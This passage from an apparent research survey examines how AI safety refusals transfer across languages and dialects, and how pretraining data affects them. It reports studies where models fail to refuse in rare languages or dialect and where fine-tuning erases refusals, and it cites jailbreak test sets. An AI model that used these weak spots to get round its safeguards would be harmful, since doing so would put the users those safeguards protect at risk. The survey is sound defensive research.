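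In this setting, better safety training made the models much safer with symbols that appeared in the safety data, but had almost no effect with symbols missing from it. The missing symbols were as common as the others when the models first learned the tasks, so a table of pretraining shares would not have revealed the problem. Inputs with a missing symbol produced activations similar to those of safe inputs.

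Real models should do better than this. Jain and colleagues declared certain combinations unsafe, so the small models had learned nothing about harm before safety training. A large model has been trained on a lot of text about poison and fraud in many languages, and can link a new refusal to that knowledge. When Neuwinger and colleagues retrained Apertus-8B, for example, it became safer even in most of the languages missing from the safety data. The artificial language shows what happens when safety training has no such knowledge to build on, which may be closer to the situation in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

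### How few languages are enough

If safety carries over to most languages missing from the training data, a developer may need examples in only a few. The most encouraging evidence is about helpfulness rather than safety. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on about 4,600 examples of good answers, which they had translated from English into 11 other languages. When they replaced 40 of the English examples with translations, fewer than four per language, the model followed instructions noticeably better in those languages.

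The model also improved in languages missing from the fine-tuning data. To see how many languages this takes, Shaham and colleagues divided a fixed number of examples among one to six languages. Performance in missing languages rose with each added language up to three or four. At that point, the model was nearly as good in a missing language as a model fine-tuned entirely in that language, and adding more languages didn't seem to help.

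Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) reached a similar number in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* with Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining data is overwhelmingly English. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 conversations and replaced 200 English ones at a time with conversations in another language. Helpfulness in languages with a moderate or large amount of pretraining text rose sharply when they added a second language and levelled off at about three. Answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, of which Llama 2 had seen very little, remained mostly nonsense. Variety in fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining but can't supply abilities the model lacks.

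Results on helpfulness are an imperfect guide to how much variety refusals need. Kew and colleagues gave an answer the lowest score if it was in the wrong language, and much of the improvement came from models learning to reply in the user's language. An English refusal of a harmful Bulgarian request would also have received the lowest score, even though it is safe. Refusals might therefore need even less variety than helpful answers do. But failing on one request in ten matters more for safety than for helpfulness.

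#### Refusals in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests refusals directly. The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused and retrained them with preference data, pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. They had 2,889 pairs in each of 12 languages and varied which languages went into the training. The smaller languages in the table are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, and the larger ones are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese:

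| Languages in the safety data | Pairs | 70B model, larger languages (%) | 70B, smaller languages (%) | 8B model, larger languages (%) | 8B, smaller languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
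| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

Training on English examples alone achieved most of the reduction in unsafe answers, but it was not enough for the 70B model, which still gave unsafe answers 13.5% of the time in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. After training on all 12 languages, the rates were 0.7% and 1.5%. With six languages, the Slovenian rate was still 11.1%, so the three or four languages that were enough for helpfulness may not be enough for refusals.

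The full set has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so this comparison mixes the effect of more languages with the effect of more examples. Training on 34,668 English pairs would have shown how much of the improvement came from the additional languages. The task may also have been easier because the models had previously been able to refuse and may have needed only to recover that ability.

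In the 8B model, English-only training seems to have worked better than training on all 12 languages, with 3.3% against 6.0% in the smaller languages. But the English-only model often replied in the wrong language. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak user may not understand a refusal in English, and replying in the wrong language would also make the model less useful for ordinary requests.

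#### Which language to train on

The researchers also retrained the 8B model on one language at a time, always with the same number of pairs. This shows how much safety each language passes on to the other 11:

| Training language | Average unsafe-answer rate in the other 11 languages (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 2.7 |
| French | 3.7 |
| German | 6.2 |
| Polish | 8.6 |
| Czech | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 8.9 |
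| Italian | 11.4 |
| Slovenian | 11.6 |
| Slovak | 11.7 |
| Portuguese | 12.1 |
| Lithuanian | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 22.0 |

Safety training mostly carries over better to other languages when it is done in a language with a lot of pretraining text. English carries over best and the two Baltic languages worst, although Portuguese does worse than Slovak, which has much less text. Shaham and colleagues found a much weaker link for helpfulness, with a correlation of only 0.22 between a language's share of the pretraining documents and how well fine-tuning in it carried over to other languages. They left English out of that calculation, and none of their languages, except perhaps Estonian and Swahili, had as little pretraining text as Latvian, so the two results may be less different than they look.

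Safety training transferred better between closely related languages than the averages suggest. After training on Portuguese, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of Spanish requests but 13.9% of Italian ones. After training on Slovak, the rate was 4.6% in Czech, 12.8% in Polish and 17.1% in Slovenian. But relatedness did not always predict transfer. Training on Latvian left the rate in Lithuanian at 18.0%, and the rate in Spanish was lower after training on English than after training on Portuguese. Shaham and colleagues tested seven Slavic languages and found no clear sign that relatedness or a shared alphabet improved the transfer of helpfulness.

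A developer with a limited budget could therefore start with English and one or two other large languages, then add one language from each family that remains weak. Data share helps in choosing the first few languages but is less useful for finding the remaining gaps. Slovenian and Lithuanian are both small languages, yet English-only training left the 70B model at 19.8% in one and 8.2% in the other.

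### Dialect and reward models

The same problem occurs with dialects of a single language, where the shortage can affect the scoring of answers as well as the examples. In much preference training, the answers are scored by a *reward model* that has learned from people's choices between better and worse answers. If the reward model scores answers in a dialect inaccurately, training may reinforce the wrong behavior in that dialect, even when it includes plenty of prompts in it.

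In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that speakers had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant.

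Some of the errors concerned safety. One reward model preferred a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer with a PIN when it was in African American Language. Another preferred a sympathetic answer about a sick dog in mainstream English but a refusal in the dialect. The reward models also favoured answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect, so training with them would discourage a model from replying in the user's dialect.

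The evidence from text that people wrote or spoke themselves was mixed. On pairs of social media posts and transcribed speech, six reward models gave higher scores to the mainstream version, nine to the dialect version, and two showed no clear preference. Reward models don't usually score text without a prompt, as they did here, but the result is still a reason for caution about the translated data.

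Mire and colleagues suspect that African American Language is too rare in the training data. They ran a program that estimates how closely a text resembles the dialect on the public datasets behind 13 of the reward models. The average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written texts in the dialect. Across the 13 models, a higher score goes with a smaller drop in accuracy, but the correlation is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance. All of these datasets contain so little of the dialect that we can't tell from them what a larger share would do.

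*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) measures whether chat models refuse less in the dialect, which the study of reward models doesn't. It compares prompts in which users state their identity with prompts in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In one of the models tested, dialect cut the odds of a refusal by about 98%, but the model's readiness to refuse varied enormously between prompts, and the average changes were only a few percentage points. On political prompts, for instance, stating an identity raised the refusal rate by 8.2 points and dialect removed the increase. Fewer refusals are an improvement if the prompts are harmless and a failure if they are not, and the paper describes the refusals that dialect removed both as a penalty on users and as a safeguard.

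Refusal rates can also vary with literary style, which is even harder to count in a training set than dialect.

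## What happens to safety when the pretraining data is changed

Most of the retraining experiments described so far changed the safety examples and kept the pretrained model the same. The reverse experiment is to pretrain models on different corpora and then give them all the same safety training. If some end up less safe, the cause must be the pretraining data or chance. Pretraining is expensive, so these experiments use small models.

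### 150 models from 25 data recipes

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) could separate the effect of the data from the effect of chance because they had several models for each corpus. They started from pretrained models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released in *DataDecide* for 25 *data recipes*. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus defined by its sources, filtering, deduplication (removing repeated text) and mixing. Each recipe has three models with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens each. The three differ only in their *pretraining seed*, a number that sets the model's random starting values and the order of the data.

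Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Each model then responded to each of 3,212 harmful requests 20 times. The requests came from public test sets and were worded to get past safety training. An AI judge decided which answers were refusals, and the researchers left out incoherent answers. This gave each model a non-refusal rate for every request.

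If two models fail on the same requests, their lists correlate strongly. But a rate based on 20 answers is partly luck, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers removed this effect with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Each ρ is one model's reliability, an estimate of how well its list would correlate with a second list made from 20 fresh answers. To calculate it, the researchers made one list from the model's odd-numbered answers and another from its even-numbered ones. If these half-lists correlate at h, the reliability of the full list is 2h / (1 + h).

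In an early test on one recipe, copies of the same pretrained model had an ordinary correlation of 0.930, and the reliabilities were around 0.945. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives 0.984, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement was noise. Models from different pretraining runs had an ordinary correlation of 0.767, which the same correction raises only to 0.81, so most of their disagreement was real.

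The averages over all 25 recipes were similar:

| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for every recipe. For the one recipe where the researchers tried a different set of safety examples, the gap between the first two rows hardly changed.

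The seed explains little of the difference between runs. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, the three models correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same recipe with different seeds. Tiny uncontrolled differences in how the chips carry out the calculations are enough to produce a different model.

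Runs differ partly in how strongly each request activates the model's refusal direction. For each request, the researchers set this strength in one model to its value in a model from another run. The first model's pattern of failures then became much more like the second's, which closed about half the gap between the two kinds of pair.

Even a perfect description of the corpus would therefore do little to help a developer predict which requests a model will fail on. The failures can still be predicted to some extent, since even models from different recipes correlate at 0.779. Some requests are hard for nearly all of these models and others are easy for nearly all, so testing a similar model would be more informative than studying the data. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern across languages.

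#### How often a model fails

The recipe matters more for a model's average non-refusal rate. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in this average to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety examples. Data composition may therefore help forecast the average, even though it hardly helps forecast particular failures.

The 49% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. One reason is an unusual recipe that keeps only the 3% of documents in a large web corpus that a classifier rated most educational. Its models failed to refuse 34.7% of the time, while the averages for the other 24 recipes ranged from 24.6% to 30.3%. Without that recipe, the published averages imply that differences between recipes would account for a little under 30% of the variation, assuming the variation within recipes stayed the same.

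The results also depend on the judge, which misclassified many refusals as compliance. When the researchers corrected for these errors using human labels, the overall average fell from 52.8% to 27.8%. With a second AI judge, the recipe accounted for only 23% of the variation and the pretraining run for 49%.

Chance also makes it hard to compare two corpora by training one model on each. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. A developer who trains only one full-size model per corpus therefore can't tell how much of a small difference in safety comes from the data.

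#### Sources and mixtures

Some of the recipes differ in only one respect, which makes them more useful for questions about data share. Four of them leave sources out of Dolma 1.7, a corpus of web pages, code, forum posts and other text. Three others mix Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. The rates below include the correction for the judge's errors:

| Recipe | Non-refusal rate (%) |
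|---|---|
| Dolma, complete | 28.7 |
| Dolma without Reddit | 28.4 |
| Dolma without code | 28.2 |
| Dolma without code and mathematics | 27.3 |
| Dolma without Flan (a set of instruction tasks) | 26.7 |
| 75% Dolma, 25% DCLM | 27.6 |
| 50% Dolma, 50% DCLM | 27.5 |
| 25% Dolma, 75% DCLM | 28.0 |
| DCLM only | 25.7 |

Leaving out a source changed the rate by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance with six models per recipe. The rate is three points lower for DCLM than for Dolma, but it does not fall steadily as the share of DCLM in a mixture of the two increases.

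Reddit is the closest thing here to a register, because much of it is informal. Removing it barely changed the overall rate. But the researchers did not compare formal and informal requests, so models trained without Reddit could still be worse at refusing requests in slang.

Magnusson and colleagues describe the recipes by their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing, and don't mention changing the languages in any of them. The recipes are also fairly similar collections of text, whereas one language can have thousands of times as much text as another. A language's share could therefore still have a large effect on individual failures, even though the recipe has a small one. If someone released a similar set of models with different shares of one language, the Turkish experiment would take much less compute. Safety training and testing for all the recipes took Chang and colleagues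 only about 5,000 GPU-hours, because the pretrained models already existed.

### The proportion of toxic text

Another experiment did vary the share of one ingredient, although the ingredient was toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, to a fixed amount of cleaned web text. They raised 4chan's share of the mix from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and pretrained two models with about a billion parameters each at every step. An automatic scorer then rated the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

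Straight after pretraining, models with more 4chan text were more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. The score was 41.4 with none and 49.5 with 10%. After later training, the pattern was different:

| 4chan share of pretraining text (%) | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15 | 37.5 | 26.9 |
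| 20 | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Toxicity falls as the share increases to 10% or 15%, then starts to rise. With only two models per share, the differences after supervised fine-tuning are too small to mean much, but those after preference training are substantial.

Li and colleagues found the same dip, lowest at 10% 4chan text, when they used *steering*, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. Strong steering lowered the score to 19.8 in the model trained without 4chan text and to 2.6 in the model trained with 10%. It also damaged the 10% model's ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the other model's.

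The researchers' explanation is that a model needs examples of toxic text to form a clear internal concept of toxicity, which later training can then act on. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained on none. Past a certain share of 4chan text, the model's stronger tendency to write toxic text may outweigh this benefit.

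The evidence on harmful requests is weaker. With strong steering, the unsafe-answer rate on 200 requests was 46% for the model without 4chan text and 38.5% for the model with 10% 4chan text, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of toxicity from that of informal language, because 4chan posts are full of both abuse and slang. The main lesson for forecasting is that the relationship between safety and a text type's share of the pretraining data can reverse during later training, so a forecast based on models fresh from pretraining could be wrong about whether more of that text helps or hurts.

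### Removing and rewriting harmful text

If some exposure to harmful text is useful, removing all of it could make a model less safe. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and pretrained models on different selections and rewritings of it. All the models in the table below then had the same instruction training, which included safety examples.

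At that point, the models looked about equally safe. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. This training is harmless in itself, but earlier studies had found that such training can weaken refusals. The standard model's unsafe-answer rate nearly quadrupled, while the rates of the safety-pretrained models rose only a little. The table gives the rates after the mathematics training, with each row from the third onwards adding to the one above:

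| Pretraining data | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus moderately harmful text, rewritten with explanations of the harm | 33.6 |
| Plus dialogues that refuse very harmful requests | 25.1 |
| Plus educational text about why such requests are harmful | 20.0 |

Maini and colleagues also tried marking harmful passages with a special token. This lowered the rate to about 8% when done during pretraining, but only to about 30% when done during fine-tuning alone.

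Removing all but the safest text raised the rate by five points, which fits the 4chan results. But if the two figures come from one pretraining run each, chance could explain the difference. In Chang and colleagues' study, a single model's average typically differed from the long-run average for its recipe by about 3.4 points, so two models from the same recipe could easily differ by five points. That study used a different test, but its models were of a similar size. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall from 43.8% to 20.0%.

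These results are a problem for forecasts based on data shares. All five versions could have a similar mix of languages and subjects, yet the highest rate is more than twice the lowest. How the text treats harmful subjects matters here, and a table of shares doesn't include that. The refusal dialogues are also effectively safety training, placed earlier than usual. The experiment therefore shows that developers can build some safety into pretraining, but not that ordinary differences between corpora have effects this large.

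### Safety judgements throughout the corpus

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, used a small classifier to label each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining data as safe or unsafe. They inserted each label, which they call a *safety reflection*, into the text after its passage. A model trained on this text learns to judge its own writing as it goes along and to stop after an unsafe passage.

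The researchers pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this text. Because they also put reflections into its later training, it is fairer to compare it with a model that had reflections only in later training than with a standard model, which differs in both stages. The model with reflections in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with reflections only in later training, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

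Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. Learning to reflect earlier helped when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, which quickly erased the habit in the model that had learned it only in later training. Pretraining with reflections helped at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But among models pretrained without reflections, larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe answers, so the advantage may be smaller in the far larger models that companies sell.

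The protection also depended on measures that a company can enforce only while it controls the model, such as mixing a few of its own examples into any fine-tuning data. Removing these measures raised the unsafe-answer rate from 0% to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to about 80% after harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also retested the published safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues. After harmful fine-tuning, both that model and the standard model gave unsafe answers more than 75% of the time, so the safety-pretrained model's resistance to harmless fine-tuning did not extend to harmful fine-tuning.

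#### Harmful abilities from harmless text

To see whether removing harmful text also removes harmful abilities, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of compounds and their effects on health. A warning that a compound causes a dangerous effect counts as harmless in this world, but naming a compound for someone who wants to cause that effect counts as harmful. They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on text about these compounds and then gave them safety training. The table shows the results for four versions of the pretraining data. The unsafe-answer rates are from after a further round of harmless fine-tuning:

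| Treatment of the pretraining text | Unsafe answers (%) | Accuracy on harmless questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 43.2 | – |
| Harmful text rewritten more safely | 62.0 | – |
| Harmful text and warnings removed | near 0 | 53.9 |
| Harmful text removed, reflections added | 2.2 | 75.0 |

Models that had never seen the harmful text could still work out harmful answers from the warnings. Removing the warnings too prevented this, but also removed much of the knowledge the models needed for harmless questions. A model may therefore learn a harmful ability from related text even when its corpus contains no harmful text.

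### Removing one subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed a whole subject, medicine, from a corpus of educational web pages while trying to keep related subjects such as biology. They did this by dropping whole documents or hiding individual medical tokens. They also tried leaving those tokens readable but not training the model to predict them.

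The filtering greatly reduced medical ability. Models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology and medicine. Hiding the tokens raised the loss on medical text to that of an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for removing documents.

Rathi and Radford then taught each model to refuse medical questions and answer general ones, and tested it on new questions of both kinds. The model with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general questions noticeably more often. The model that could read the medical tokens but had not learned to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with whole documents removed learned the distinction poorly,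 refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.

Having little pretraining text on a topic evidently doesn't always make refusals harder to learn. The researchers propose that a model can easily distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't, and can use this difference as a signal to refuse. That would also explain why removing medical text had the opposite effect to removing toxic text. A model trained without toxic text has still seen most of the same words in other contexts, so it can't recognise toxicity by unfamiliar words alone.

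However, the refusal training covered medicine directly, whereas a language with little pretraining text usually has few refusal examples too. The result is closer to that for Amharic and Yoruba in Apertus-8B, where unsafe answers became rare once Neuwinger and colleagues added safety examples in those languages.

The medical questions were also harmless questions that ordinary people search for, and the models only had to refuse the whole subject. Real safety training has to separate harmful medical requests from harmless ones. That may be harder for a model trained on little medical text, since neurology and infectious disease were harder to tell apart in the filtered models' internal activations.

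The refusal test also compared only a normal amount of medical text with very little. Rathi and Radford varied how much text they filtered out, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, but they measured only the loss for those models. So their results can't show whether refusals in medicine would change gradually or suddenly as the share of medical text in the corpus fell.

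## Forecasting weak spots before deployment

Most correlations in this field describe languages that researchers have already tested. Developers also need predictions for untested languages, and those predictions are much easier to get wrong.

For a forecast to be useful, the developer has to write down the predicted unsafe-answer rates, the requests, the judge and the rate that will count as weak before running the test, since any of these would be easy to adjust afterwards. The test then has to cover languages or model families that were not used to build the forecast.

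The forecast must also beat guesses that need no data shares. One is to assume that every language has the same rate as English, which would have failed badly for Olmo-3.1-32B, whose unsafe answers were rare in English but not after translation. Another is the average rate in the languages already tested. The hardest to beat is probably a forecast from general ability, because exam scores already correlate with unsafe answers in many models. The usual way to express the comparison is

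skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast / average error of the simple guess)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that is no better than the guess, and negative for a worse one.

If the forecast is a probability that a language is weak, the Brier score is more suitable. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a weak language and 0 for any other. If 12 of 60 languages are weak, giving every language a 20% chance scores 0.16, so a useful forecast has to score lower. It should also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the languages with a 30% forecast turn out to be weak. Halving every probability would leave the ranking of the languages unchanged, but the forecast would no longer be calibrated. That doesn't matter if a developer only wants to know which languages to test first, but it does if they want to skip testing languages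 below some level of risk.

### Choosing the inputs

The obvious method is a regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Candidate inputs are each language's share of the training data, its tokenizer fertility, its relatedness to larger languages, and how closely the model's internal representations of it align with those of English. The developer should also include the number of safety examples in each language, a figure outsiders rarely know.

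Fertility may add little. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, compared 159 models in nine languages and found no tokenizer measure that consistently predicted performance across model families, tasks and languages. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers 123 models with 54 tokenizers, is more positive. A combination of nine measures correctly predicted which of two new tokenizers was better 89% of the time. But the researchers had to fit the measures separately for each language, which is impossible for a language without results.

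Relatedness overlaps with the other inputs. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that models reuse more of their internal grammar mechanisms between similar languages. But similar languages also share more tokens, and the study had too little data to separate the two effects. A forecast doesn't need to separate them as long as similarity and shared tokens go together in the new language too. It could fail for a language like Tajik, which is closely related to Persian but uses a different alphabet.

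A developer can use alignment to forecast weak spots only after pretraining. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence on alignment as correlational, which would be enough for a forecast if the correlation held in new languages.

### A worked model: school mathematics in 15 languages

No published study has carried out this whole procedure for refusals. The closest precedent is a study of mathematics. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) turned 100 school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Native speakers translated the templates, or checked translations of them, in 14 languages besides English. The researchers then gave 20 versions of each problem to 46 model configurations, counting a model with reasoning switched on and off as two.

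Their regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. All the inputs except reasoning are in standard deviations, so their weights are comparable:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Model size (logarithm) | 1.77 |
| Common Crawl pages in the language (logarithm) | 0.77 |
| Reasoning switched on | 0.67 |
| Grammatical distance from English | −0.25 |
| Fertility compared with other models in the same language | −0.04 |
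| Pages × model size | −0.27 |
| Pages × reasoning | −0.20 |

Given the weight for pages, ten times as much web text adds about 0.9 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% correct to 71%. The last two rows are interactions, in which one input changes the effect of another. The weight of web text falls from 0.77 in a model of about 7 billion parameters to about 0.51 in one of 25 billion. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a quarter to a third of this interaction occurs because strong models are already close to 100% in large languages.

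The formula also includes an adjustment for each model family, model, language, problem and model-language pair to capture what the inputs in the table don't explain.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one language at a time, refitted everything on the other 14 and predicted each model's accuracy in the missing one. The average error was 5.98 percentage points, 39% lower than when they used each model's average accuracy in the other languages. For the average of all models in a language, the error was 3.17 points, an improvement of 63%.

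They then let the forecast use a few problems in the new language:

| Problem templates tested in the new language | Error for one model (points) | Error for the average of all models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.73 | 1.44 |

The forecast was less accurate with one or two templates than with none, probably because the formula treats each problem as equally hard in every language. A further analysis showed that difficulty varies a great deal between languages, so an odd result on one problem distorts the estimate for the whole language. Harmful requests vary in the same way, so trying two or three of them in a new language could also mislead a developer.

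The language inputs accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in each language. So the formula is good at predicting which languages are hard for models in general, but poor at predicting which ones a particular model will struggle with. One of its worst predictions was for Apertus-70B in English, where it predicted 75% and the model scored 23%.

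One reason is that a language's share of Common Crawl is the same for every model, whatever its developer trained on. Results from the model families with public data suggest that using real shares would help. Olmo's pretraining data is about 90% English, and its models scored higher in English than in other languages, by 42 points for Olmo 2 and 25 for Olmo 3. The gap was 7 points for EuroLLM, whose data is 50% English. Apertus, whose data is 40% English, scored 21 points lower in English than in other languages. The gaps follow the order expected from the English shares, but these families also differ in their later training, and a lack of English text can't explain Apertus's poor English score.

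#### Leaving out whole model families

Enevoldsen and colleagues did not hold out whole model families. When they predicted a model's accuracy in Estonian, they already knew how it did in the other 14 languages. A forecast for a new family would lack the family adjustment, which has a standard deviation of 1.31 in log-odds. A shift of that size would move a model's accuracy from 50% to either 79% or 21%. But it would move accuracy in all the model's languages in the same direction, so the forecast could still be useful for ranking the languages.

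*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tests a way to forecast a new model's rate of unsafe answers. It maps 79 models by how similar their answers are, then predicts each new model's rate from its neighbours and its own answers to a few requests. Five requests were enough to make the predictions more accurate than using the average for other models from the same provider. Maps built from harmless requests worked about as well as those built from a typical category of harmful ones. But the study split the models at random, so a "new" model often had relatives among the known ones. It also examined differences between models, not between languages.

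### When the outcome is refusal

Unlike accuracy on mathematics problems, the unsafe-answer rate depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored answers to harmful requests in low-resource languages in two ways. A program that looked for refusal phrases put the unsafe-answer rate at 96.0%, and an AI judge with a detailed scoring guide put it at 2.7%. A regression fitted to the program's labels would mostly predict where models fail to produce a standard English refusal.

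The shape of the relationship also changes. Accuracy in mathematics generally rises with the amount of text, whereas harmful answers may be most common in the middle of the range. An invented example shows why that is a problem for a regression:

| Data share | Able to answer (%) | Fails to refuse when able (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 16.0 |
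| 0.01% | 40 | 30 | 12.0 |
| 0.001% | 5 | 40 | 2.0 |

A straight line through the last column is almost flat, so a simple regression would make data share look almost irrelevant. The developer should predict the two middle columns separately and multiply the predictions. This also requires testing the model on harmless requests, to measure whether it can answer.

Refusals also depend more than mathematics does on decisions that corpus statistics don't record, such as how cautious a company wants its model to be. Leaving out whole model families is therefore a harder test for refusals than for mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' item response study, a simple table of past results did better than the full formula when they left out a company's models.

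Low rates also make the scoring noisier. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of 200 requests in one language, the margin of error is about plus or minus three points, so the test can't reliably distinguish that language from one at 3% or 7%. Without a larger test, nobody could tell whether a two-point forecast error came from the forecast or the measurement.

### From loss to refusal

A regression on past models is necessary because no existing theory predicts refusals from the training data. Such a theory would need to predict the loss from the data, ability from the loss, and refusals from ability and safety training. Scaling laws such as ATLAS predict only the loss.

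Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is already unreliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, fluctuated or showed no trend. On one reading test, changing the text used to measure the loss also reversed which of two training corpora seemed better.

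Loss tracks ability much more closely when the pretraining data stays the same. Models with equal loss then tend to have equal abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on this to compare model designs with little compute, but warn that it doesn't hold when the data changes. A forecast about data shares has to compare different data, so it can't use this method.

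For the final step there is even less to go on. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that alignment has no law comparable to those for loss, and proposes measuring one for each risk separately:

effort needed to reach a fixed safety target = a × N^α

Here N measures the model's scale, and a and α are fitted numbers. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In existing data on small text classifiers, α was 0.60 for the computation needed to keep successful attacks below 10%, so a tenfold increase in scale needed about four times as much computation. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated preferences. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify.

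Canale fixed the analysis plans in advance, which is good practice for forecasts too. But these laws relate safety to a model's scale, not to how much of its training data is in a given language. The exponents also differ so much between risks that there is little reason to expect any of them to hold for refusals in Swahili.

### Small trial models

A developer might try to work around the lack of a theory by training small models on the planned data, giving them safety training and measuring their refusals. This is attractive because small models take much less compute to train. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, if the amount of data grows with the model.

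A threshold could make such a trial dangerously reassuring. Suppose a model with 500 million parameters can understand requests in a language only if that language makes up at least 0.5% of its training data, while a model with 50 billion parameters needs only 0.02%. (These numbers are invented, but Gu and colleagues' explanation implies that the required share falls as models grow.) A language with a 0.1% share falls between the two thresholds. The small model would seem safe because it responds with harmless nonsense, but the large model would understand the requests, and the trial wouldn't show whether it will refuse them.

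Running trials at several small sizes doesn't help if all of them are on the same side of the threshold, because a curve fitted to the results describes only that side. The developer should therefore measure comprehension alongside refusals and distrust the results for any language the small models don't yet understand.

Extrapolation is risky even without a threshold. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near those sizes but diverged farther from them. Small models are also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only 4 settings per size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

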